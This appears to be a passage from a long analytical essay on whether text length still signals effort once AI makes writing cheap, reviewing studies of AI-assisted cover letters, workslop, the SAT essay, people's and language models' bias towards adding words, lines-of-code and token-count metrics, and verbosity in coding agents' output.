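In this study, employers who had recently hired for similar work discounted tailored letters more than inexperienced employers did. Spence's account would predict this, since employers in it revise their beliefs after seeing how their hires turn out. Workers also got more offers when they spent longer editing the AI's draft. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher offer rate, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted applications. The study can't establish that the editing caused the offers, since workers may have edited more when a job suited them. But if it did, the effort that helped was revision, which may not make a letter any longer.

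### Who gains most from cheap text

AI doesn't have to help weak writers most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, write the quality of a pitch as

$$s = a + e_n + G e_g + \epsilon$$

where $a$ is the sender's effort, $e_n$ is expertise, $e_g$ is how much AI improves that sender's pitch, $G$ is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't, and $\epsilon$ is noise. What matters is how $e_g$ varies with $e_n$. If AI gives novices the larger boost, pitches become more alike and readers find it harder to pick out the experts. If experts gain much more, because they know what to ask for and can spot errors, the gap widens and readers can judge better than before.

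Experiments by Cowgill and colleagues in 2023 mostly found the first pattern. People wrote cover letters or start-up pitches in one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Other participants, who had experience of hiring or investing in the field, guessed which writers were experts. Access to ChatGPT raised their errors by 4 to 9 per cent on the measures the researchers emphasise, but the difference in average squared error, the plainest measure, was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern reversed for writers from countries where English isn't the main language. ChatGPT helped the experts in this group more than the novices, and the evaluators' accuracy improved.

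The evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT. They rated those pitches slightly better written but did not think their authors were any more likely to be experts. They discounted the polish correctly on average, but they still had more trouble telling which authors were experts. They were also willing to pay about \$2 more, on top of \$37, for a background check or market research.

Readers can also protect themselves by judging a text by the parts that are hard to fake. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, had 137 students in the Netherlands write cover letters to one of four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. Recruiters from those companies rated the ChatGPT letters higher, with the largest gains for weaker applicants, but were no more likely to want to interview the writers. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a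 modest effect on interviews. ChatGPT had improved the introductions and conclusions, but not the clarity or the applicant's motivation, which recruiters cared about most. In a second experiment, recruiters did no better than chance at identifying the letters written with ChatGPT's help.

Some recruiters may be abandoning cover letters. NHH's *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications* describes a Norwegian study in which recruiters gave cover letters very little weight and relied more on interviews, where applicants have to answer without a prepared text.

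### When impressive prose counts against a paper

A signal can also reverse, as in the last row of the table, and something like this may have happened in science. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They scored the complexity of the writing with a formula based on sentence and word length, and checked whether papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex papers were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI writing, but less likely if they did. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

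Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Their measure doesn't cover the length of the papers, and the comparison isn't an experiment. They detected AI use from the wording of abstracts, which probably misses authors who revise heavily. The papers they caught may therefore come disproportionately from people who accepted a draft without much revision, and the most ornate abstracts may come from those who revised least. If so, unrevised text is the warning sign, and AI assistance by itself is weaker evidence of poor research. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) supports a similar distinction with an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, which suggests that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of weaker scholarship.

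How quickly readers adjust probably depends on whether they find out they were wrong. An employer on Freelancer.com learns within days whether the website works. A panel that awards research grants may wait years to learn whether a project succeeded, and never learns what the rejected applicants would have done. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that polish is losing its value as a sign of competence in grant proposals while panels go on rewarding it, and predicts an arms race in surface quality. The argument is based on experience of research funding, not data on proposals, but slow feedback makes it plausible. Many office reports get no feedback of this kind, because nobody goes back to check whether the analysis was good.

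### Workslop

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, so the recipient has to do the thinking. The term comes from a 2025 survey by BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40 per cent of full-time desk workers in the United States had received some in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to sort out. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* adds that respondents estimated that workslop made up 15.4 per cent of the work content they received.

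These figures are uncertain because the respondents had to judge both that a document was poor and that a machine had written it, and the Dutch recruiters could not identify machine-written text. People also sent their colleagues poor documents before ChatGPT, and a single survey cannot show how much the problem has grown. The headline cost of \$9 million a year for a company of 10,000 is an extrapolation, roughly equal to \$186 a month, the estimated cost per affected employee, multiplied by twelve months and 4,000 people. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,150 workers on one page and as 1,004 in *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, perhaps because it reported results while the survey was still running. BetterUp also sells a platform that its infographic presents as the solution. The survey is good evidence that many people feel burdened by such documents, but weak evidence of how much time they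 lose.

It is weaker still as evidence about length, because BetterUp's examples of workslop include "overly tightened summaries" as well as "lengthy reports". The suspicion that workslop creates is more relevant here. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) quotes the researchers as writing that recipients begin to wonder whether the sender used AI to produce "large blocks of text instead of thinking it through". A reader who wonders this no longer treats length as a sign of effort.

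### When it is sensible to go by length

Length can still be evidence of content even when it is no longer evidence of effort, so a reader who wants thorough coverage may reasonably start with the longer document.

How much a reader should infer from length depends on what else they know. In the first row of the table, a long text is three and a half times as likely to come from a careful writer as from a careless one. If a colleague's record already suggests an 80 per cent chance that they were careful, a long report raises it to 93 per cent. If the report comes from a group in which only one writer in ten is careful, the same length raises the chance to 28 per cent, and a reader who forgets where the report came from is likely to overestimate it.

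Rough cues are also more useful when time is short. Galdin told Tuck School of Business that employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. She and Silbert estimate that a worker's visible traits, such as reputation and country, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Before ChatGPT, employers who skimmed proposals for signs of effort were using the best evidence available.

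A signal of effort should count for less when better evidence is available. In the data from before ChatGPT, the link between a good proposal and a five-star job shrank by 41 per cent once Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time the worker had spent writing the proposal. With a refined measure of that time, the link was no longer statistically detectable. Anyone who had watched the worker write would have had little use for the proposal as a signal. Likewise, someone who has read a report closely should have little use for its length.

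A longer text may leave its reader worse off even when it contains more information. Gureckis (2026), in *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*, complains of scientific papers that are rigorous, polished with AI and exhausting to read, with too many figures and 60-page appendices. He contrasts them with papers from the typewriter era, when keeping a sentence could mean retyping a page, so writers had to decide whether it was worth the trouble. He offers no measurements, but the mechanism is simple. The effort that discouraged people with nothing to say from writing also made people with a lot to say choose what to include.

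## Why writers add words instead of cutting them

Being able to produce text easily makes overlong writing possible, but it doesn't explain why writers choose it. Most obviously, they may expect to be rewarded for length, but they may also not think of cutting, or misjudge how readers will take the extra material. These causes have different remedies. Someone who pads for a reward should stop when the reward ends, while someone who forgets about cutting may only need a reminder. A writer who misjudges readers is already worse off for adding words, and would benefit from learning how readers react.

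### Long essays and high scores

In March 2005, the SAT, an American university admissions test, added a 25-minute essay. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, told Connecticut Public (2005) that he went through some sample essays and found he could score the ungraded ones before reading them. He then compared word counts with scores and found the highest correlation he had seen in test data. According to figures he gave the New York Times, cited by the journalism magazine CJR, essays of about 100 words got the lowest score of one, essays of about 400 words got the top score of six, and anyone grading by length alone would have been right more than 90 per cent of the time.

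Perelman used the graded samples that the College Board, which devised the test, had made public. *Brevity Is the Deathknell for a Good SAT Score* (2005), a blog post that reproduces part of the newspaper report, lists 15 from a booklet for schools, 23 from the Board's website and 16 that the Board used to train graders. Samples like these are meant to show what each score looks like, so they probably include more very good and very bad essays than a random batch would. That alone would strengthen the correlation. Suppose an essay's length $L$ is related to its score $S$ by

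$$L = a + bS + e$$

where $e$ is random variation with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the correlation between length and score is

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

which rises as the scores spread out. In a set with equal numbers of essays at each score from one to six, $\sigma_S$ is 1.71. If $r$ were 0.9 in that set, it would be only 0.77 among students whose scores bunched in the middle with a $\sigma_S$ of 1, even though length and score were related in the same way. These correlations are invented, but they show why Perelman's 90 per cent may not carry over to ordinary test takers.

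The correlation also doesn't show that graders rewarded length, because stronger students may write more. A student who writes only 100 words in 25 minutes has probably run out of ideas or struggled with the language, and a grader who never noticed the essay's length would still have reason to score it low. Developing two examples also takes more words than developing one. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to pad some essays and leave others alone, as Goldberg and colleagues did with peer reviews.

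Perelman had other reasons to think the test rewarded bad writing. In the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT*, he quoted a sentence from a wordy essay with a perfect score, which argued that getting rid of secrecy might eliminate "many problems, such as internal division, but also possibly hate". He also objected that the official scoring guide allowed factual errors that didn't affect an essay's quality. A student who can make up evidence can fill a page faster than one who has to remember it, so length may have been a poor measure of knowledge on this test.

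Students' beliefs about scoring matter more to the argument about writers than the graders' actual reasons. Perelman said he could guess a sample's score from across a room by its length. A student or teacher who noticed that longer essays scored higher would have had good reason to aim for length, whatever the cause. We can't tell from the samples how many students did this, or whether the words they added were padding.

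### Overlooking what could go

Writers may also add when nobody rewards them for it. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on whether people notice improvements made by taking something away. The tasks included steadying a Lego structure, improving a miniature golf course, making a grid symmetrical and rewriting the summary of an article. In a Lego task described in UVA Darden's *Add Value Through Subtraction*, 59 per cent of participants bought and added bricks to steady a platform when they could have removed a single brick. UVA Batten School gives a more extreme figure from three studies with blocks, where only 2 to 12 per cent of people removed any.

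Adams and colleagues think that people often fail to consider removal, rather than considering it and rejecting it. Participants were less likely to find a useful removal when the instructions didn't hint at one, when they had one attempt instead of several, and when they had more to keep in mind. The effect of the hint is the best evidence for this, because a hint should make little difference to someone who has already considered removal and rejected it. Someone drafting a report against a deadline has all three disadvantages, since nobody has mentioned cutting, there is time for only one pass, and the subject takes up most of their attention.

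The best figures on editing text come from *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the summary task. The researchers gave people in the United States a newspaper article with a 76-word summary and asked them to revise the summary. Some participants had to make it more than 12 words longer or shorter, so adding and cutting took about the same work. Others could satisfy the rule by cutting six words or adding 18. The researchers told some people to "change" the summary and others to "improve" it. They also gave the same tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and recorded how often each group made the summary longer.

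| Instruction | Easier option | People who lengthened the summary | GPT-4o outputs that lengthened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Neither | 55% | 99% |
| Change | Cutting | 42% | 88% |
| Improve | Neither | 69% | 99% |
| Improve | Cutting | 56% | 100% |

The people in this experiment only mildly preferred adding. When cutting was easier and the instruction was neutral, most of them cut. But the word "improve" made them more likely to add, and more than half of those who saw it lengthened the summary, even though cutting would have taken a third as many words. An earlier experiment by Uhler and colleagues found a smaller difference between "edit" and "improve" (65 against 73 per cent), which could have been due to chance. Its instructions used the key verb twice, compared with four times in the later experiment.

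These results have limits. The researchers discarded more than four in ten of the human responses in the later experiment, some because the length had not changed. A longer summary isn't necessarily padded, since a 76-word summary may have left out something important. The final word count also doesn't show individual edits, so someone who cut 20 words and added 35 counts as an adder.

Other replications have had mixed results. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, say that another team repeated three of the original eight experiments and confirmed the bias. Uhler and colleagues mention a further study that found a weaker bias, and say that its strength varies between cultures. They also report criticisms of the grid task, including that it started with unequal numbers of filled and empty squares, which may have made filling squares more likely.

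*Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary in Nature, points out that removing something doesn't require imagining anything that isn't already there, which is a reason to expect the bias to be weaker in some settings. Editing seems to be one of them, because every word that could be cut is already on the page. This may be why Uhler and colleagues found a weaker preference for adding than the block studies did.

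Even when writers do think of cutting, they may not want to. Uhler and colleagues list several possible reasons, including dislike of waste and the sunk cost fallacy. Someone who spent an afternoon on a paragraph, for example, may keep it because of the time already spent. The habit of adding may also come partly from past rewards. Uhler and colleagues cite research in which people got more recognition for additions and seemed less creative when they removed things, and another study in which longer shortlisted novels were more likely to win prizes. If so, reward and habit are hard to separate, since a writer praised for additions for years may keep adding without expecting a reward.

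### Do language models have the same habit?

The table suggests that GPT-4o had a much stronger bias towards adding than people did. When adding and cutting were equally easy, GPT-4, the model before it, lengthened the summary 78 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for people given the same task. When cutting was easier, GPT-4 lengthened it 91 per cent of the time and people 39 per cent.

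But the models were bad at following the length rule. Only 20 of GPT-4o's 540 summaries fell outside the forbidden range. Nearly all the others were longer than the original, but by fewer words than the rule required, so most additions were small. The experiment is better evidence of a tendency to add words than of heavy padding.

Santagata and De Nobili found that two of three language models usually shortened a text when asked to improve it, while the third usually lengthened it. They had each model summarise Wikipedia's introduction to the Roman Empire 1,000 times, then edit each summary to improve it. GPT-3.5 Turbo lengthened its summaries 1.6 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 per cent and Mistral 7B 59 per cent. When the prompt attributed the summary to someone else, the figures were 38, 39 and 75 per cent.

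The starting texts may explain the difference between the two sets of results. Santagata and De Nobili's models revised summaries they had just written at their usual length, while Uhler and colleagues' models revised a short summary supplied by the researchers. A model that drifts towards its usual length would lengthen a short supplied summary more often than one of its own. Asking one model to revise summaries of several lengths would test this.

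Results also varied in tasks that didn't involve writing. Santagata and De Nobili described two Lego towers to models, one with four bricks and one with five, and asked for the simplest way to make them equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 trials, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98 per cent of its valid answers. When asked to improve a soup that already had 50 ingredients, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested only additions in 27.5 per cent of its answers. These models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

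A model could pick up a habit of adding even if no annotator rewarded it. Uhler and colleagues cite an analysis by Winter and colleagues, which found that English words such as "add" and "more" were more common than "subtract" and "less". After verbs of change, and especially verbs of improvement, GPT-3 was more likely to predict "adding" than "removing". Text from the internet may therefore teach a model that improving something means adding to it. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also trained on human preferences, so their outputs can't show where the habit came from.

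### Weak points that drag down strong ones

Writers may also add points because they think every good one will help, when some make readers less impressed. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, compared people putting together an offer with people judging it. In one experiment, students imagined advertising a hotel with a five-star pool and a three-star restaurant, and 72 per cent chose to mention both. They expected customers to pay \$99 a night if the advertisement listed both and \$93 if it listed only the pool. Other students, acting as customers, each saw one version and offered \$92 if it listed both and \$109 if it listed only the pool.

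Similarly, adding \$15 for textbooks to a scholarship's \$1,750 tuition credit lowered recipients' ratings of its generosity from 4.29 to 3.34 out of seven, although 32 of the 50 students designing the scholarship expected the extra \$15 to make it look more generous. People also rated a \$750 fine for littering as more severe than the same fine plus two hours of community service, but 25 of 29 government employees recommended the combination.

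According to Weaver and colleagues, the gap arises because presenters consider items one at a time and include any that seem good, as if readers would add up their values. Readers instead form one impression of the whole, which is closer to an average. To test this, the researchers told some participants to memorise the parts of the scholarship and others to form a general impression. Among presenters, 21 of the 27 memorisers included the textbook money, compared with 13 of the 30 who formed an impression. Among recipients, the extra \$15 lowered ratings only for those who formed an impression.

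None of this involved much reading. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" Reasons*, came closer to ordinary prose by using real public information campaigns. They showed smokers either an American health agency's ten reasons to quit, which included a lower risk of heart attack and better-smelling clothes, or just the two strongest. Smokers who saw two reasons were more inclined to quit than those who saw ten (5.36 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale). Students likewise reported a stronger intention to vote after seeing three reasons than after seeing ten (6.25 against 5.54). But when the researchers showed both smoking lists to 34 other people and asked which would persuade more smokers, 88 per cent chose the longer one.

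Many of these experiments were small. The smoking result comes from 34 smokers, and about 5 to 7 per cent of students responded to the surveys about voting and exercise. All the outcomes were ratings or stated intentions. In a larger experiment, 223 evaluators rated the persuasiveness of reasons to attend the University of Michigan. One reason scored 4.48 and ten reasons scored 4.01, a difference the researchers describe as not particularly large.

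A weak reason isn't quite the same as padding. Better-smelling clothes are a real benefit of quitting smoking, and a smoker might want to know about them. But the experiments show that writers can include too much even when they would do better, by their own standards, with less. That fits poorly with the idea that writers pad because readers reward it.

### When does more help?

These results seem to conflict with studies in which more text raised ratings. Chaiken's students found six arguments more persuasive than two, and Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators gave padded peer reviews higher scores.

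Part of the conflict disappears if readers average new points with the opinion they already had. If $s_0$ is that opinion, $w_0$ is its weight, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the strengths of the points, each with a weight of 1, the reader's judgement after $n$ points is

$$J_n = \frac{w_0 s_0 + s_1 + \dots + s_n}{w_0 + n}$$

and one more point changes it to

$$J_{n+1} = J_n + \frac{s_{n+1} - J_n}{w_0 + n + 1}$$

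The new point therefore helps if it is stronger than the judgement so far and hurts if it is weaker. Suppose a reader starts at a neutral 4 on a seven-point scale, with $w_0 = 1$. One point worth 7 raises the judgement to 5.5. A second point worth 7 raises it to 6, but a second point worth 5 lowers it to 5.33. Six arguments of similar strength could thus persuade better than two, while adding a three-star restaurant to a five-star pool lowers the judgement. A mediocre point would also help a text that had so far made a poor impression.

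Averaging can't easily explain the padded reviews, because a repeated heading has no merit to average in. But the form had a separate box for each part of the review, which may have encouraged evaluators to judge each part separately. Weaver and colleagues' memorisers also attended to separate parts, and the weak addition did no harm in their case.

How closely people read also seems to matter. Weaver, Hock and Garcia note that in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, students with little at stake found nine bad arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, while those with a lot at stake found the three more persuasive. In Weaver, Hock and Garcia's own study of reasons to exercise, people who enjoy thinking hard responded better to three reasons than to ten. Those who enjoy it less responded slightly better to ten, though that difference could have been due to chance.

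Presenters and evaluators may also disagree partly because, in most of the presenter experiments, presenters saw both versions while each evaluator saw only one. Someone comparing the two scholarships can see that one is worth \$15 more, but a recipient who sees only that one may wonder why anyone bothered to add \$15. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since instructions to form an impression changed presenters' choices even when they saw both scholarships.

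If comparison does favour additions, it could affect the training of language models. Like a presenter comparing two scholarships, an annotator choosing between two answers may notice an extra point in one as something the other lacks. A user who saw only the shorter answer might not miss the extra point. Weaver and colleagues didn't test this with annotators or AI answers.

### Who pays for cutting

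Finally, a writer may know that a shorter text would be better and still decide that it isn't worth the work. A writer can lengthen a summary by adding any fact from the article, but to shorten it they have to decide which facts the reader can do without. Conversable Economist's *Are Subtractions Underrated* (2021), a post on an economics blog, observes that people working on a paper now tend to answer any concern by adding a little or a lot. It argues that this habit is based on the assumptions that longer explanations are clearer and that "the reader's time has zero cost".

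Cutting a text takes the author's time but saves the readers' time. Suppose a 3,000-word report contains 600 words that its readers don't need, and the author would take an hour to find and remove them. At 240 words a minute, the cut would save each reader two and a half minutes. With more than 24 readers, it would save more time than it took. With 100 readers, it would save them over four hours in total, but the author would still lose an hour and might get no credit for it. Spending an hour cutting a long, verbose email to one colleague, however, would take more time than it saved, even if both people's time counted equally.

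## Lines of code and tokens as measures of work

Programmers keep reading and changing a program for as long as people use it, so unnecessary code can waste their time for years. Managers have nevertheless counted lines of code as output, and in 2026 some companies began ranking engineers by the tokens their AI tools consumed. These counts help test whether people produce too much when they expect to be judged by the amount, because the engineers know what their employer is counting.

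### Sixteen lines or six

This function, in the programming language Python, works out what a small shop should charge for an order, with 10 per cent off for ten or more of the same item:

```python
def order_price(item, quantity):
    if item == "pen":
        total = 2 * quantity
        if quantity >= 10:
            total = total * 0.9
        return total
    if item == "pad":
        total = 3 * quantity
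        if quantity >= 10:
            total = total * 0.9
        return total
    if item == "ink":
        total = 8 * quantity
        if quantity >= 10:
            total = total * 0.9
        return total
```

Refactoring means rewriting code without changing what it does. After refactoring, the program might look like this:

```python
PRICES = {"pen": 2, "pad": 3, "ink": 8}

def order_price(item, quantity):
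    total = PRICES[item] * quantity
    if quantity >= 10:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

Not counting the blank line, the first version has 16 lines and the second has six, and both give the same prices for pens, pads and ink. With 20 products, the first would need 101 lines, while the second could still fit into six. If work were measured in lines of code, a programmer who spent a morning replacing the first version with the second would be credited with minus ten lines.

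The shorter version is also easier to maintain. If the shop raises the threshold for the discount to 20 items, a programmer has to change one line in the second version but three in the first. If they miss one of the three, that product will keep the old threshold. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis that put maintenance at around 70 per cent of the cost of software.

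People don't agree on how to count lines. Bruneaux, in *Why lines of code fall short as a developer productivity metric*, distinguishes physical lines, which include comments and blanks, from logical lines, which include only those that do something. A program that adds two numbers and prints the result takes three logical lines in Python. Bruneaux counts seven for the Java version but lists only five.

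### Lines spent

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that managers counted lines of code because they wrongly saw programs as manufactured goods. He called lines per month a costly measure because it encourages "insipid code", and said that anyone who counted lines should regard them as "lines spent", not "lines produced".

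A well-known story from Apple makes the same point. MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) quotes Andy Hertzfeld, who worked on the original Macintosh, on another Apple team's rush to finish the software for the Lisa computer in early 1982. Some managers had every engineer submit a form each Friday that included the number of lines of code written that week. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the graphics software QuickDraw, thought this was silly. After a week of rewriting QuickDraw code, he entered minus 2,000, according to the condensed version in the Computer History Museum's *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*.

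Counting time instead of lines would also have had problems. In another of the museum's anecdotes, a reporter asked Steve Jobs how many man-years QuickDraw had taken. Atkinson said he had worked on it on and off for four years, and Jobs told the reporter 24, counting each of Atkinson's years as six ordinary ones.

The form would have recorded some of Atkinson's most useful work as a loss, but the story doesn't show that anyone padded their code to improve their numbers. Dijkstra believed such measures had that effect, but he gave no data.

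### What size is good for

Line counts work better for estimating the cost of a whole system. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* gives figures from the software writer Steve McConnell, based on industry averages. A system of 10,000 lines takes 13.5 staff-months, and one of 100,000 lines takes 170. If effort $E$ grows with size $S$ as

$$E = aS^b$$

then these figures imply that $b = \log_{10}(170/13.5) \approx 1.1$. Effort therefore grows slightly faster than size. Staff on the smaller system average about 740 lines a month and those on the larger one about 590, so a manager comparing the teams by lines per month would think the second was a fifth less productive. Averages also hide how much effort varies between systems of the same size, and an estimator has to guess the number of lines before anyone has written them.

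Bruneaux accepts this use of line counts and adds others that also give programmers no reason to write more code. One is planning the replacement of an old system. Another is deciding how to review a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues check before merging it into the program, since a change of 5,000 lines needs a different approach from one of 50.

### Ranking engineers by tokens

"Tokenmaxxing" means using as many AI tokens as possible, on the assumption that heavy users are the most productive. The best-known example is Claudeonomics, a leaderboard that a Meta employee built and named after Anthropic's Claude. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it listed the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 employees and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leaderboard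 closed two days after a news site revealed it. According to a notice, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee took it down without the company asking.

Some executives favoured high token use. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning \$500,000 used less than \$250,000 worth of tokens. The reporter Tim Fernholz pointed out in WBUR's *Why the tech world is ‘tokenmaxxing’* that Nvidia makes money whenever anyone uses a token. He compared judging engineers by their token use to judging bus drivers by how much fuel they burn.

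The best evidence that engineers inflated their AI use comes from engineers who told Gergely Orosz of *The Pulse* that they or their colleagues had done it. A Microsoft engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it prototype features with no intention of building them. The engineer did this out of fear of seeming to use too little AI, not to top a leaderboard. At Salesforce, where a tool showed each person's spending against an expected minimum, engineers looked up their colleagues' figures and aimed to spend slightly more than the average.

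Employees can feel pressure to use more tokens even when their company doesn't officially reward high use. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon staff heard that tokenmaxxing would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway.

These accounts fit the claim that people overproduce when they expect others to judge them by quantity. They come from a small number of unnamed engineers, so they can't show how common the behaviour was. The waste also differs from padding in that nobody has to read or maintain a prototype that its author throws away.

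DORA, a research programme on software team performance, is mostly critical of tokenmaxxing. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, Conaway (2026) says that token counts invite "productivity theater", as Goodhart's law would predict, and that leaderboards can lead engineers to keep their best methods from colleagues. Conaway also says that the teams with the biggest budgets often get only slightly more done at ten times the cost, but that figure comes from a Medium blog post, not DORA's research.

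### Twice the output for ten times the tokens

Jellyfish, a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, reports similarly in *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) that the heaviest users produce twice as much with ten times the tokens. The study covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026, and matches token use to pull requests for about 7,500 of them. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and those in the top tenth used about 69 million.

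The tenfold difference is therefore in tokens per pull request. TechRadar's *How to embrace the spirit of ‘Tokenmaxxing’ without breaking the bank* restates it as a tenfold difference in total tokens, which is a different quantity:

$$\text{total tokens} = \text{pull requests} \times \text{tokens per pull request}$$

Someone who merges twice as many pull requests and uses ten times as many tokens on each uses 20 times as many tokens in total. Jellyfish's figures for total use can't be used to check this, because they go no higher than the 90th percentile, which was 380 million tokens a month, compared with a median of 51 million. The doubling of output is also approximate, since developers with the lowest token use merged 0.77 pull requests a week and those with the highest merged 2.15, nearly three times as many.

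Heavy use could be worth the money even at 20 times the tokens. Over the quarter, the fifth of developers who spent the least on tokens averaged about \$3 and 11 merged pull requests each. The fifth who spent the most averaged \$1,822 and 23 merged pull requests. If the extra tokens caused the difference, each additional pull request cost about \$150. A developer who earns \$150,000 a year and merges 11 pull requests a quarter is paid about \$3,400 per pull request.

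But the comparison can't show that the tokens caused the difference. Productive developers may have been more eager to use AI, or heavy users may have split their work into smaller pull requests. The \$150 also excludes the time colleagues spent on review.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the academic economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a related question with data on code instead of tokens. They examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using public records and usage data from GitHub's owner, Microsoft. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks.

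| What they measured | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

A manager who judged these developers by lines of code would think they were producing 17 times as much, but the number of releases rose by less than a third. Lines per release rose about 13-fold.

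That doesn't mean that twelve of every thirteen lines are padding. A release may do more than it used to, and some of the code may not have reached users yet. Demirer and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that people still have to review and release the code. In their model, the useful AI output at a stage of production is

$$e = \min(a, \phi h)$$

where $a$ is the amount the AI produces, $h$ is the time people spend reviewing it and $\phi$ is how much they can review per unit of time. If a reviewer has four hours and can check 500 lines an hour, then raising the AI's output from 2,000 lines to 10,000 adds 8,000 lines but nothing useful. Lines of code would keep rising in this case even if every one of them was well written.

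### Do agents write more than they need?

An engineer at a large technology company, whom WBUR identifies only as A, says that her employer tracks the share of its code that AI writes and wants to increase it. She finds the code "more bloated" than what a person would write. Studies of code that agents have submitted to public projects show more variation. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the median human pull request changed 52 lines, compared with 63 for OpenAI's Codex, 76 for GitHub Copilot and 495 for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code's figure may be higher because people gave it bigger jobs, and the data end in July 2025.

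Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Code, Less Reuse* that agents and people differed more in how many lines they removed than in how many they added. Agents added an average of 23.8 lines and removed 16.6, while people added 23.0 and removed 25.5. On average, the agents' changes therefore made programs longer, and the human changes made them slightly shorter. The gap in deletions may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't mark it as statistically significant.

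The most direct measurement of padding in code is in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grew in stages, so that each agent had to keep extending its own code. It defines verbosity as the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other code. By this measure, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written projects, and it became more verbose during 75.5 per cent of runs. Instructions to write better code cut the initial verbosity by up to a third, but verbosity then grew as fast as it did without them.

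Some of the 2.3-fold difference may come from the measure. Orlanski and colleagues based the 137 patterns partly on waste they had seen in agents' code, so the patterns may miss waste more typical of human code. The comparison over time avoids this problem because it applies the same patterns to the same agent.

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 tasks of about five rounds each and looked for cases where an agent rewrote an existing function instead of using it. The share of runs containing such a case rose from 13.8 per cent by the end of the first round to 50.8 per cent by the end of the fifth, although the code passed about as many tests as before.

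This rise doesn't show that the agents got worse. A run that contains one rewritten function counts from then on, so the share can only go up. If 13.8 per cent of the remaining runs had gone wrong in each round, the share after five rounds would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.138)^5 \approx 52\%$$

which is slightly more than Ma and colleagues found. Better evidence of a decline is that agents used 83.9 per cent of the relevant functions they had written themselves at first, but only 69.1 per cent by the last round. They had opened nearly all of these functions in each round, so they weren't rewriting them because they had failed to find them.

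By contrast, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports more duplicated lines in files written by people than in files written by AI, mainly because people repeated code across files. Huang and colleagues offer a possible explanation, that people copy and paste while language models write the same logic again in different words. A search for matching text would find only the copied code.

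When Huang and colleagues compared the meaning of functions instead, agents' pull requests scored 1.87 times as high for redundancy as people's. They did this for only one project and scored each pull request by its most redundant new function, so pull requests that added more functions had more chances of a high score. Reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, less hostile than those on people's. Reviewers may not notice redundancy, or may not mind it.

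### Do people have to rewrite it?

If agents' code were full of waste, programmers might soon have to change or delete it. Fernholz told WBUR that the amount of code deleted within about two weeks of being written had risen by 861 per cent with AI adoption, but did not name the source. If this figure counts deleted lines rather than the share of lines deleted, much of the rise could come from developers writing more code. An 861 per cent increase means 9.6 times as many deletions, while the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study wrote 17.3 times as many lines. If both figures applied to the same developers, the share of code they deleted would have fallen.

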